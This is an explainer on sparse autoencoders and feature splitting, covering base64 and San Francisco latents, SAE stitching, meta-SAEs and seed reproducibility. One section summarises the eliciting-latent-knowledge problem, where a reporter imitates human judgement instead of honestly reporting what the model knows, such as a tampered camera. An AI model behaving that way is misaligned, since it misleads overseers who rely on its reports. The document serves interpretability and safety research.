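# Feature splitting and whether neural networks have a canonical level of conceptual detail

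## Features, dictionaries and what a canonical set of concepts would be

A sparse autoencoder is a small model that researchers train to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can often name. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder has several narrow parts where a smaller one had a single broad part. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one part for base64 text (computer data written as letters and digits) in a dictionary, or set, of 512 parts, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Both dictionaries describe the same network, and it is not obvious which of them, if either, contains the network's concept of base64.

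The same difficulty arises well beyond base64. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, needs units that people can understand one at a time and that together account for what the network does. If the units change with the dictionary size a researcher picks, then a claim such as "this network has a concept of base64" is partly about the dictionary. To work out how much it depends on the dictionary, we first need to define some terms, because the literature uses "feature" to mean two different things.

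### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each output of a layer is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so its activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) is a list of 512 numbers.

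Individually, these numbers often have no distinct meaning. One neuron in that network responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. But a neuron is only one axis of the space, and a network's concepts need not line up with the axes. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two concepts, one along each axis, and someone rotates the arrangement by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original.

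This suggests looking for concepts in directions instead of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each v is a fixed direction for one property of the input ("is in French", "mentions a dog"), and each a measures how strongly the input has that property. From here on, a feature is a property that the network represents, usually in this way. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points to possible exceptions to the strong version. For instance, days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in a two-dimensional plane in some language models, although researchers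 still dispute whether those circles are single features or several ordinary ones combined. Most work on sparse autoencoders needs only the weak version to hold for the concepts being studied.

### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed the superposition hypothesis, that networks get around this limit by using overlapping directions, so that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

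Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and point the three directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A colour's vector is then the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the amount of that primary. Some different colours have the same vector. Dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), gives (1/3, 0). Salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), gives 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on the first neuron, and its green and blue cancel on the second, so its vector is also (1/3, 0). This happens because the three directions add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of every primary to a colour leaves its vector unchanged.

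The ambiguity disappears if we allow at most two of the three features to be present at once. Two colours with the same vector can differ only by an equal amount of every primary, and if each colour lacks at least one primary, that amount must be zero. This restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three primaries.

A simple way to read the values back is to measure how far the vector extends along each of the three directions and then replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. For pure red at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so after the ReLU only red is left, at the right strength. Shi and colleagues show that this readout is exact whenever just one feature is active. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the measurements are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The readout then gives red as 0.8 and misses green entirely, even though the vector still determines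 both amounts uniquely.

Overlap causes little error when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work out a case in which two features share a single neuron, one at +1 and the other at −1, and each occurs independently with probability p. A ReLU readout fails only when both occur together, so its expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Reserving the neuron for one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing therefore produces less error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Small networks learn similar arrangements through training. *Toy Models of Superposition* reported features spread out as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, but left open how far the result applies to real networks.

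In all of these examples, someone supplied the directions. For a trained language model, nobody knows the directions or even how many there should be. Finding them is harder than reading values along known directions, because different sets of directions can account for the same activations, and choosing between those sets requires assumptions beyond accurate reconstruction. Much of the trouble with feature splitting comes from this ambiguity.

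### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for estimating the directions. It re-expresses an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. The basic version has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

Encoder: z = ReLU(Ux + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

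The activation vector x has n entries. U is an m × n matrix, and each row is a direction along which the encoder measures x. The m numbers in b shift these measurements up or down, acting as thresholds, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result, z, is a list of m activation strengths, one for each latent. A latent is active on an input when its entry is above zero.

D is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Column i, written Dᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The vector c is a constant offset. Written out in full, the reconstruction is

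x̂ = c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₘDₘ

and apart from the offset this has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. The method rests on that resemblance. If the network's activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, then a dictionary that rebuilds them from few latents at a time might have those same directions as its columns.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second term penalises a lack of sparsity in z, which S(z) measures, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of that penalty. The most direct measure is L0, the number of active latents, but a count changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Early sparse autoencoders used L1 instead, the sum of the activation strengths. But L1 can fall without z becoming sparser. If every entry of z halves and every column of D doubles,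 the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty drops by half. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every column at one. Even with this constraint, weaker activations lower the L1 penalty, so training shrinks them and makes the reconstruction somewhat worse.

Training adjusts U, b, D and c. The researcher chooses the rest, most importantly the dictionary size m and the penalty strength λ. A higher λ means fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The TopK variant keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the researcher picks k directly and needs no penalty. Bricken and colleagues tried values of m from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-neuron layer, and nothing in the equations identifies any of these sizes as correct. The researcher therefore sets the dictionary size without knowing how many features the network has, or whether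 there is such a number.

The loss also leaves out what later layers do with x, since it compares x only with x̂. A latent could therefore capture a regularity in the data that plays no part in the network's behaviour.

### Latents and features

A latent is one unit of a trained autoencoder. Its row of U determines when it fires, and its column of D determines what it contributes. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, also call these units "features". It is useful to keep the two terms separate because every trained autoencoder has latents, but showing that a latent matches a feature of the network requires evidence.

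There is sometimes good evidence that a latent reflects something in the network. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script in detail. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, even though the autoencoder's training had used no information about predictions. That would be hard to explain if the latent were merely a by-product of the method. However, the latent did not match Arabic script perfectly. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those five.

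Results on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on them. When every feature was equally common, two widely used designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, reproduced about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to them. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) TopK recovered 99.9 percent under the same conditions. The synthetic features lacked the correlations and hierarchies one would expect in language, so these figures can't tell us how often latents in real models are features. They do show that a respectable reconstruction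 score is weak evidence that the latents match the true features, and that a seemingly minor design choice can determine whether they match.

Counts of latents also call for caution. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers noted at its release that many of the latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million distinct features.

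### Three conditions for canonical units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. A smaller dictionary would then capture the same set more coarsely, and feature splitting would be a gain in resolution, much as a city on a small-scale map becomes a set of districts on a larger-scale one. They took no side on whether a network is in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

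Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. This definition is precise enough to test the hope of finding such a set.

Uniqueness means that no other set is equally good, apart from the same latents in a different order. Two dictionaries that fit the same activations about equally well with different latents would count against uniqueness. This could happen, for instance, because their training began from different random weights.

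A complete set includes everything the network represents at a given layer. If adding a latent from another dictionary improves the reconstruction, the original dictionary was incomplete. Leask and colleagues test for this by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction doesn't improve, however, both dictionaries could still be missing the same thing. Their sorting of the larger dictionary's latents into new ones and variants of old ones is also somewhat arbitrary because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the similarities form a continuous range and the researchers set the threshold.

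Atomicity requires that no unit break down into simpler ones. A latent for "blue square" would violate it if the network represents colour and shape separately. As evidence against atomicity, Leask and colleagues look for latents whose decoder direction is close to a sum of a few more general directions, each with its own meaning. Their best-known case is a latent for Albert Einstein that breaks down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Shi and colleagues caution that the decomposition uses only the decoder directions, and that no one has tested by intervention whether the network uses the parts.

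Another complication with atomicity is that a concept can divide into either cases or ingredients. Base64 text divides into cases, since some tokens are letters and others are digits. "Blue square" divides into ingredients, since everything it describes is both blue and square. If we divide by cases, a latent for digits in base64 is more basic than a latent for base64 in general, which fits the conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach the true features. If we divide by ingredients, the digit latent is a compound of "base64" and "digit", so the general base64 latent is more basic. A larger dictionary can therefore look closer to atomic features when judged by cases but further from them when judged by ingredients. Leask and colleagues test for ingredients.

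All three conditions apply to any list of units, including the network's neurons. The architecture fixes which neurons there are, and together they reproduce every activation vector perfectly, so the list is about as unique and complete as possible. But neurons fail the remaining condition, because a single neuron can respond to both citations and Korean text. When a dictionary fails a condition, it is harder to tell why. The network may have no canonical units, or it may have them and the sparse autoencoder does not find them, and the failure looks the same either way. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a canonical set, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

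### Reading answers off a model's internal state

Whether such units exist matters for an AI safety problem called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden and is unrelated to the latents of an autoencoder. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, a thief would tamper with the camera and take the diamond, leaving the picture unchanged. A predictor that forecasts the picture correctly in such a case must reflect the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A second component, the reporter, has access to that state and is supposed to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. A direct translator is a reporter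 that answers by converting the predictor's state into human terms. Christiano and colleagues fear getting a human simulator instead, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases cannot separate them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove more generally that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

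A direct translator, however, needs concepts in the model to translate from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor reasons with a definite set of variables, and they expect each human concept to be some function of those variables. In their example, the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, so the diamond can be located by searching through the points. The predictor's concepts are far finer than ours, but this causes no problem because the example specifies what they are. A trained network's variables are not specified in this way, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to propose them. A canonical set would give the reporter a fixed vocabulary to match with human words. If the vocabulary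 instead depends on a dictionary size that a researcher picked, it is much less clear what the reporter should be faithful to, although a translation might not need a unique list. Friedl and colleagues raise the more basic worry that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs at all.

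## What larger dictionaries find in the same network

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in a deliberately simple one-layer transformer. (Most language models are transformers, usually with dozens of layers.) Their main examples come from dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all trained with the same sparsity penalty.

### Base64 and the word "the"

The three base64 latents in the dictionary of 4,096 covered roughly the same tokens as the single one in the dictionary of 512. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. One clue was that it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 can encode any kind of data, but the strings that most activated the third latent contained stretches of encoded ASCII (ordinary readable characters), while the top examples for the other two contained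 none. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

These divisions match differences in what the network predicts. The letter and digit latents mostly favour the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the way software splits text into tokens. Two adjacent digits would normally form one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token. The network had learned this regularity, which the single base64 latent obscures. But a network could make the same predictions by combining separate representations of "base64" and "digit", so the split doesn't show that this network has a concept of digits in base64.

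Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had narrower versions, including one for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra and topology that did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory that did so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". A still larger dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in one context or another.

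If latents only split as dictionaries grew, they would form a tree, and each smaller dictionary would be a coarser version of the next. To test this, Bricken and colleagues linked latents from different dictionaries whenever the two had similar activations on the tokens where one of them fired. The links for technical writing did not form a tree. Latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, so a narrow latent could descend from two broader ones. This is a problem for the comparison with maps of different scales, because districts nest inside cities, but the latents of a larger dictionary do not always nest inside those of a smaller one.

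Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return the "true features", and they used this idea to explain splitting. On their account, features with similar effects on the output have similar directions, so they form clusters. For example, a full stop in almost any context makes a space and a capital letter likely to follow, so features for full stops in different contexts would point in similar directions. A small dictionary covers such a cluster with one latent. If this is right, picking the correct number of latents matters less than it seems.

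The conjecture also explains why the small dictionaries had many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as an initial "P". These latents were odd because the network could get the same effect from statistics about which token follows which, without using this layer. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, which suggests that the original latent was a blend of them. Still, if the list of true features were finite, latents should stop dividing once a dictionary had found them all. That point should be easier to reach in a one-layer network, which probably has fewer features than a large one, but in these examples latents divided at every step up in dictionary size.

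### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

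Splitting appeared here too. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. In the largest dictionary, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, measured by the cosine similarity of decoder directions, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were somewhat further away. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents in this neighbourhood that did not seem to come from splitting, because none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

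Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. For each concept they searched, they gave the model a phrase naming it, took the five most active latents on the last token, had the model describe what each responds to, and asked a person whether any description fitted. Several broader latents can pick out a concept together, so the reconstruction may still contain the information about a borough that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

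Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

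The word "live" matters because many latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, therefore had only about 12 million live ones, so a 32-fold increase in size brought roughly an 11-fold increase in live latents. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

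This makes the list of concepts depend heavily on the dictionary. The frequency cutoff differs between 1 million and 34 million latents, and neither cutoff corresponds to any known boundary in the model. The autoencoder's training text closely resembled the model's own, so it is unclear whether rare concepts lack latents because the model represents them poorly or because the autoencoder seldom sees them. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had. They also questioned whether counting features was "even the right frame."

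Concepts might also disappear as dictionaries grow. A critical post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, took 22 safety-related latents that the paper listed for the smallest dictionary and looked for related ones among those it listed for the largest. It found matches for only 7, including a latent for planning terrorist attacks but not those for betrayal or enriching nuclear material. Readers replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, and one estimated an 80 percent chance of finding more matches in the full dictionary. We can't determine how many latents vanished from partial lists, because that requires comparing every latent in one dictionary with every latent in another.

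### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed such a comparison, called SAE stitching. They used eight dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. These eight were trained on the same data with the same sparsity penalty. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

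| Latents in the GPT-2 dictionary | Active latents per token (L0) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls each time the dictionary doubles in size. Beyond 6,144 latents, the number of active latents barely changes, so the further drop in error does not come from using more latents at a time. The last doubling still reduces the error by 5 to 6 percent.

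Stitching relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. A researcher can therefore take latent j from the larger dictionary, with its encoder row and its decoder direction, and add its term to the smaller dictionary's output:

x̂ (stitched) = x̂ (small) + zⱼDⱼ

If adding the latent lowers the error, it contributed something the smaller dictionary was not reconstructing. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably already represented the same information. For instance, both GPT-2 dictionaries in one pair had a latent for the word "with". The two latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so adding the larger dictionary's latent to the smaller dictionary would count "with" twice.

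Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues instead compared each latent in the larger dictionary with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on where added latents began to do more harm than good.

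*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask's earlier report on the same work, gives the full count for the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 were novel and 879 were reconstruction latents. When added one at a time, 628 of the novel latents lowered the error and 29 raised it, while 281 of the reconstruction latents lowered it and 598 raised it. The shortcut therefore predicts the effect very well for novel latents but only moderately well for reconstruction latents.

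One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the dictionary of 768, with cosine similarities between 0.30 and 0.35, respond to words such as "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to "protect" and "security". When the latent is active, the error in reconstructing activations rises by 0.29 for the larger dictionary and by 0.59 for the smaller one, which lacks the latent. The 657 novel latents followed a similar pattern on average.

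Adding all 657 novel latents at once cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10 percent. The larger dictionary's error is about 18 percent lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference.

Adding the reconstruction latents would count many things twice, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked latents in the two dictionaries whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold. In each connected group, they then replaced all the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger dictionary's in a single swap. Many groups were ordinary splits. For example, a weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 has separate counterparts for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152, and its direction is close to the average of theirs. In other groups, one latent from the larger dictionary was similar to several in the smaller one, which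 is the merging that Bricken and colleagues had seen in technical text.

Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but their effect on reconstruction error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that swapping improved reconstruction on average, but in their breakdown of individual swaps the error generally rose, as Bussmann and Leask had also found. Both results could be true if a few swaps reduced the error by a large amount. Either way, many of a larger dictionary's extra latents seem to describe information the smaller one already captured, but more sparsely.

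Bussmann and Leask tried to keep only the new information from each larger dictionary. They started with the smallest dictionary, added latents from the larger ones that were unlike any already present, and retrained the decoder. The result, with about 40,000 latents, had a lower error than the original dictionary of 98,304. However, these combined dictionaries have far more latents active at a time. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 (the average number active) of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

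The smaller dictionary fails the test of completeness because novel latents improve the reconstruction. This result doesn't depend much on where the threshold lies, since 909 of the 1,536 latents across both groups lowered the error. Some of the 281 reconstruction latents among them may have done so only by strengthening an existing latent that they nearly duplicate, because the L1 penalty makes activations too weak. That explanation is much less plausible for "make sure", which had no near-duplicate. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain most of the novelty either, since Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold when the two dictionaries were the same size.

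A better objection is that adding latents also makes the description less sparse. One reader of the original post advised judging the error and L0 together, because a dictionary can always reduce its error by using more latents at once. On that view, part of the 10 percent improvement comes from reduced sparsity. The poor reconstruction of "make sure" still suggests that something specific was missing. Leask and colleagues repeated the exercise through four doublings, up to 12,288 latents, and found novel latents each time, as they did for Gemma. Stitching can only reveal a gap that a larger dictionary fills, so it cannot test the largest dictionary. But that dictionary still leaves some error, and the error was still falling when the series ended.

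### Breaking latents into parts

Merged latents raise the question of atomicity. If a latent in a large dictionary combines several from a smaller one, it should be possible to take it apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds each direction from a few directions of its own, called meta-latents:

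Dᵢ ≈ c + w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …

Here Dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, each M is the direction of a meta-latent, each w is that meta-latent's strength, and c is a constant offset. The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each latent.

The parts of the Einstein latent included science, Germany, fame, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These lists mix meaning, spelling and association, unlike the definitions a person would give.

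To check whether the parts were informative, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a description of each latent and each meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The parts clearly carry information about the whole, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough, whereas telling Einstein from other physicists would be much harder. The model also wrote each meta-latent's description after seeing the latents that use it, which could include the correct answer.

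Many of the meta-latents also closely match latents that a smaller dictionary finds directly, in this case the GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 latents, which is about the same size as the meta-SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in the large dictionary are partly combinations of directions found at smaller sizes. Leask and colleagues attribute the combining to the sparsity penalty, because using one "blue square" latent is sparser than using a "blue" latent and a "square" latent together.

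How fully the parts account for the whole is less certain. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than one would expect from unrelated directions. By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5 percent of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, although training the directions would raise this figure somewhat. But at 55 percent, a typical rebuilt direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.74 to the original, an angle of about 42 degrees. That is only just above the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used to class directions as similar.

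The unexplained part of a latent could include a direction specific to its concept. The meta-SAE describes 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using four at a time, so each meta-latent is shared by about 85 latents on average. This leaves little room for a meta-latent specific to Einstein. If the network represents Einstein by adding an Einstein direction to shared directions for science and Germany, the meta-SAE would recover the shared directions and leave most of the rest unexplained. The Einstein latent would then not be atomic, but one of its components would be a genuine concept of Einstein. The experiment cannot distinguish this case from one in which the network has no Einstein direction and "Einstein" is only a combination of general properties, because both could produce the same decomposition.

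Features could still be atomic even if a meta-SAE finds parts that they share. Bricken and colleagues expected true features to lie in clusters because related features have related effects. A meta-SAE trained on those features could save space by using one meta-latent for the centre of each cluster, which would make the features look decomposed even if they were atomic.

The amount of shared structure also depends on how the dictionary was trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a standard design with one that also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. At the largest size, meta-SAEs explained 55 percent of the variance in the standard decoder directions and 42 percent in the Matryoshka ones. Shared structure grew with dictionary size in the standard design but stayed roughly level in the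 Matryoshka design. Both were trained on the same kind of activations, so at least some of the shared structure comes from the training method rather than the network.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to remove the compounds by training a meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary for GPT-2 large and penalising any latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. With the best settings, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5 percent, and a score for how closely written descriptions matched the latents rose by 7.6 percent. In one case, separate latents for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic and permission replaced a single latent for the word "let". The penalty also made reconstruction slightly worse.

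The strongest penalty backfired, raising the correlation between latents and increasing the reconstruction error by 13 to 20 percent. Levinson's explanation is that some latents share structure because the things they represent do, so forcing their directions apart distorts the description. Levinson also notes that an Einstein latent may be a good use of a dictionary entry. A compound latent is more of a problem for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by activating it, since this may also affect unrelated contexts.

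### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) pose the most direct challenge to the idea that larger dictionaries just keep dividing features. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, call its directions atoms, and prove that, under certain conditions on the data, larger dictionaries recover longer lists of the most common atoms. This result fits the link between frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet. More surprisingly, it also implies that common latents in a small dictionary should persist in every larger one, and that a broad latent that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

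Peng and colleagues tested whether latents persist in larger dictionaries, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. For each decoder direction in the 4,096-latent dictionary, they looked for a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. About 73 percent of directions had a counterpart in all five for Google's embedding model, and 69 percent for Nvidia's. When they matched latents by the inputs that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 60 and 66 percent. The larger dictionaries kept a similar number of broad latents and added many narrow ones.

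Some broad latents also disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew. In the 512-latent dictionary for Google's model, one latent fired on nearly all inputs with the prefix "a". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent fired on only 24 percent of those beginning with "ab", 34 percent with "ap" and 39 percent with "as", and each of these prefixes had its own latent. At 131,072, the narrow latents were still there, but a general "a" latent again fired on at least 93 percent of each group. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop at 2,048 to the narrow latents being "molecules", each a mixture of the general "a" direction and a specific one. With enough latents, the dictionary can represent the two directions separately.

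However, the dip disappeared when they raised the number of active latents allowed per input in the smaller dictionaries (32 in the dictionary of 2,048) to match the 128 allowed in the largest. Splitting in this case resulted mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, not from dictionary size alone. Peng and colleagues suspect the same of the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents for Alcatraz, the Presidio and the Golden Gate Bridge have similar directions, which they take as a sign that each latent mixes a shared San Francisco direction with one for its landmark. They predict that a weaker sparsity penalty would separate the two, but nobody has tested this on Claude. The limit on active latents may also matter for the GPT-2 results, since the number active per input (L0) stayed between 42 and 44 as the dictionaries grew from 3,072 latents to 98,304.

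These results weaken the case that broad concepts are just a product of small dictionaries, but they do not show that any tested dictionary is canonical. About 30 percent of the directions did not persist, and the theory implies that every dictionary smaller than the full set of atoms is incomplete. When Peng and colleagues break latents into atoms, they use the latents of their largest dictionary as the atoms, which assumes that those latents are atomic. They studied embeddings, and name the residual stream of language models as a next step.

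No single dictionary size performs best in practice either. Leask and colleagues tested how well the best single latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could predict a known property, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. The effect of dictionary size varied across the eight datasets. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

No tested dictionary size is canonical, then, but the network could still have canonical units. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. Even if a network represented base64 as a broad concept with letters and digits beneath it, the learned dictionary could therefore lack a latent for the broad concept. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a finer division may reflect structure in the model or may only improve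 the autoencoder's score. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about the network's own representation, which comparing more dictionary sizes does not provide.

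## Whether repeated training finds the same features

A more direct test of uniqueness is to repeat the training with the same network, data and dictionary size, and change only the seed. The seed is a number that determines the autoencoder's random starting weights. A method that recovers a unique set of units should return the same set each time.

### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 3,000 in another. The simplest way to match them is to pair each decoder direction in the first run with the one in the second run that has the highest cosine similarity. Several latents can then share a counterpart. If the first run has two near-identical latents for percent signs and the second has only one, this method counts both as found again. A one-to-one assignment can pair only one of them with that latent. Researchers usually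 compute this assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the choice of method makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got almost the same set of matched latents.

Decoder directions are only comparable within one network, because another network's neurons define different axes. To compare two networks, researchers run the same text through both and correlate the activations of their latents. Comparing activations can also reveal differences between autoencoders trained on the same network. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on the same input. In the colour example, dark red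 and salmon had the same vector even though the three directions were fixed. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat two runs as equivalent only if both their decoder directions and their activations agree, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

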